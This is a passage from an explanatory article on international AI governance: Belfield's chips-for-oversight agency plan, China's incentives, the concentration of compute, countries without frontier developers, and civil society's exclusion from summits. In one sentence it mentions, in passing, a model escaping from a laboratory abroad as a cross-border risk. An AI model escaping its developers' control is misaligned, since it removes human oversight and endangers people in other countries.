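Belfield expected the agency to grow out of the institutes' network and the summits, with common safeguards as an early step. Instead, the summits turned to economic development, and the network became a forum for measurement. The American government, which would have to lead the plan, says it rejects global AI governance.

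A deeper problem with the chip agreement is that its incentive may not work for China. The agreement offers advanced chips as a reward for accepting oversight, which most countries would probably find attractive. But the United States restricts chips to stay ahead of China, and if it would keep doing so no matter how well China regulated its developers, China would gain nothing by complying. The reward may also be losing its value. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy, as they tried to develop their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

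Belfield concedes that the plan would make much less sense if computing power stopped being the main source of progress, and expects the plan to take years or decades. Parts of it could be useful sooner. Allied countries could register chips or recognise one another's tests without China, although that would do nothing about Chinese models.

### Who is missing?

Most countries have no frontier developer and no prospect of one. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries. Kenya was the only African country among the founders of the testing network. The Atlantic Council warns that a few countries develop and evaluate models that people use everywhere, and that tests designed in those countries may miss how the models behave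 in other languages and societies. The joint test in ten languages supports this. It also suggests that countries without developers can contribute knowledge of their languages, because an English-speaking laboratory cannot easily tell whether a translated request for help with fraud sounds natural in Kiswahili.

These countries have some bargaining power as customers. Tanner and colleagues report that firms are turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or too expensive. After Washington's June restrictions on Anthropic, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. They could also ask for test results and incident warnings, but so far most seem to have asked mainly for access.

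Civil society groups have had a different complaint since the start. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaigners and other groups wrote to the British prime minister that the summit had marginalised the people most affected by AI. For many of them, safety means preventing harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions about jobs, harassment with fake images and intrusive monitoring of workers. There is a reasonable case for a narrower agenda at international meetings, because a country can ban a biased hiring tool by itself but can't protect itself alone from an engineered virus or a model that escapes from a laboratory abroad.

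Current harms are among the easier subjects for governments to agree on. At Évian, G7 leaders committed to coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and to chatbots that adapt to a child's age. No government expects to gain an advantage over its rivals from harming children, so competition hinders agreement less than it does on frontier models.

The groups that raised such harms have been less successful at gaining access. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission of about 44 people. Tanner and colleagues describe its members as heads of state and government, heads of UN agencies and industry executives, including people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anyone, including campaigners, could speak at the Global Dialogue in Geneva that month.
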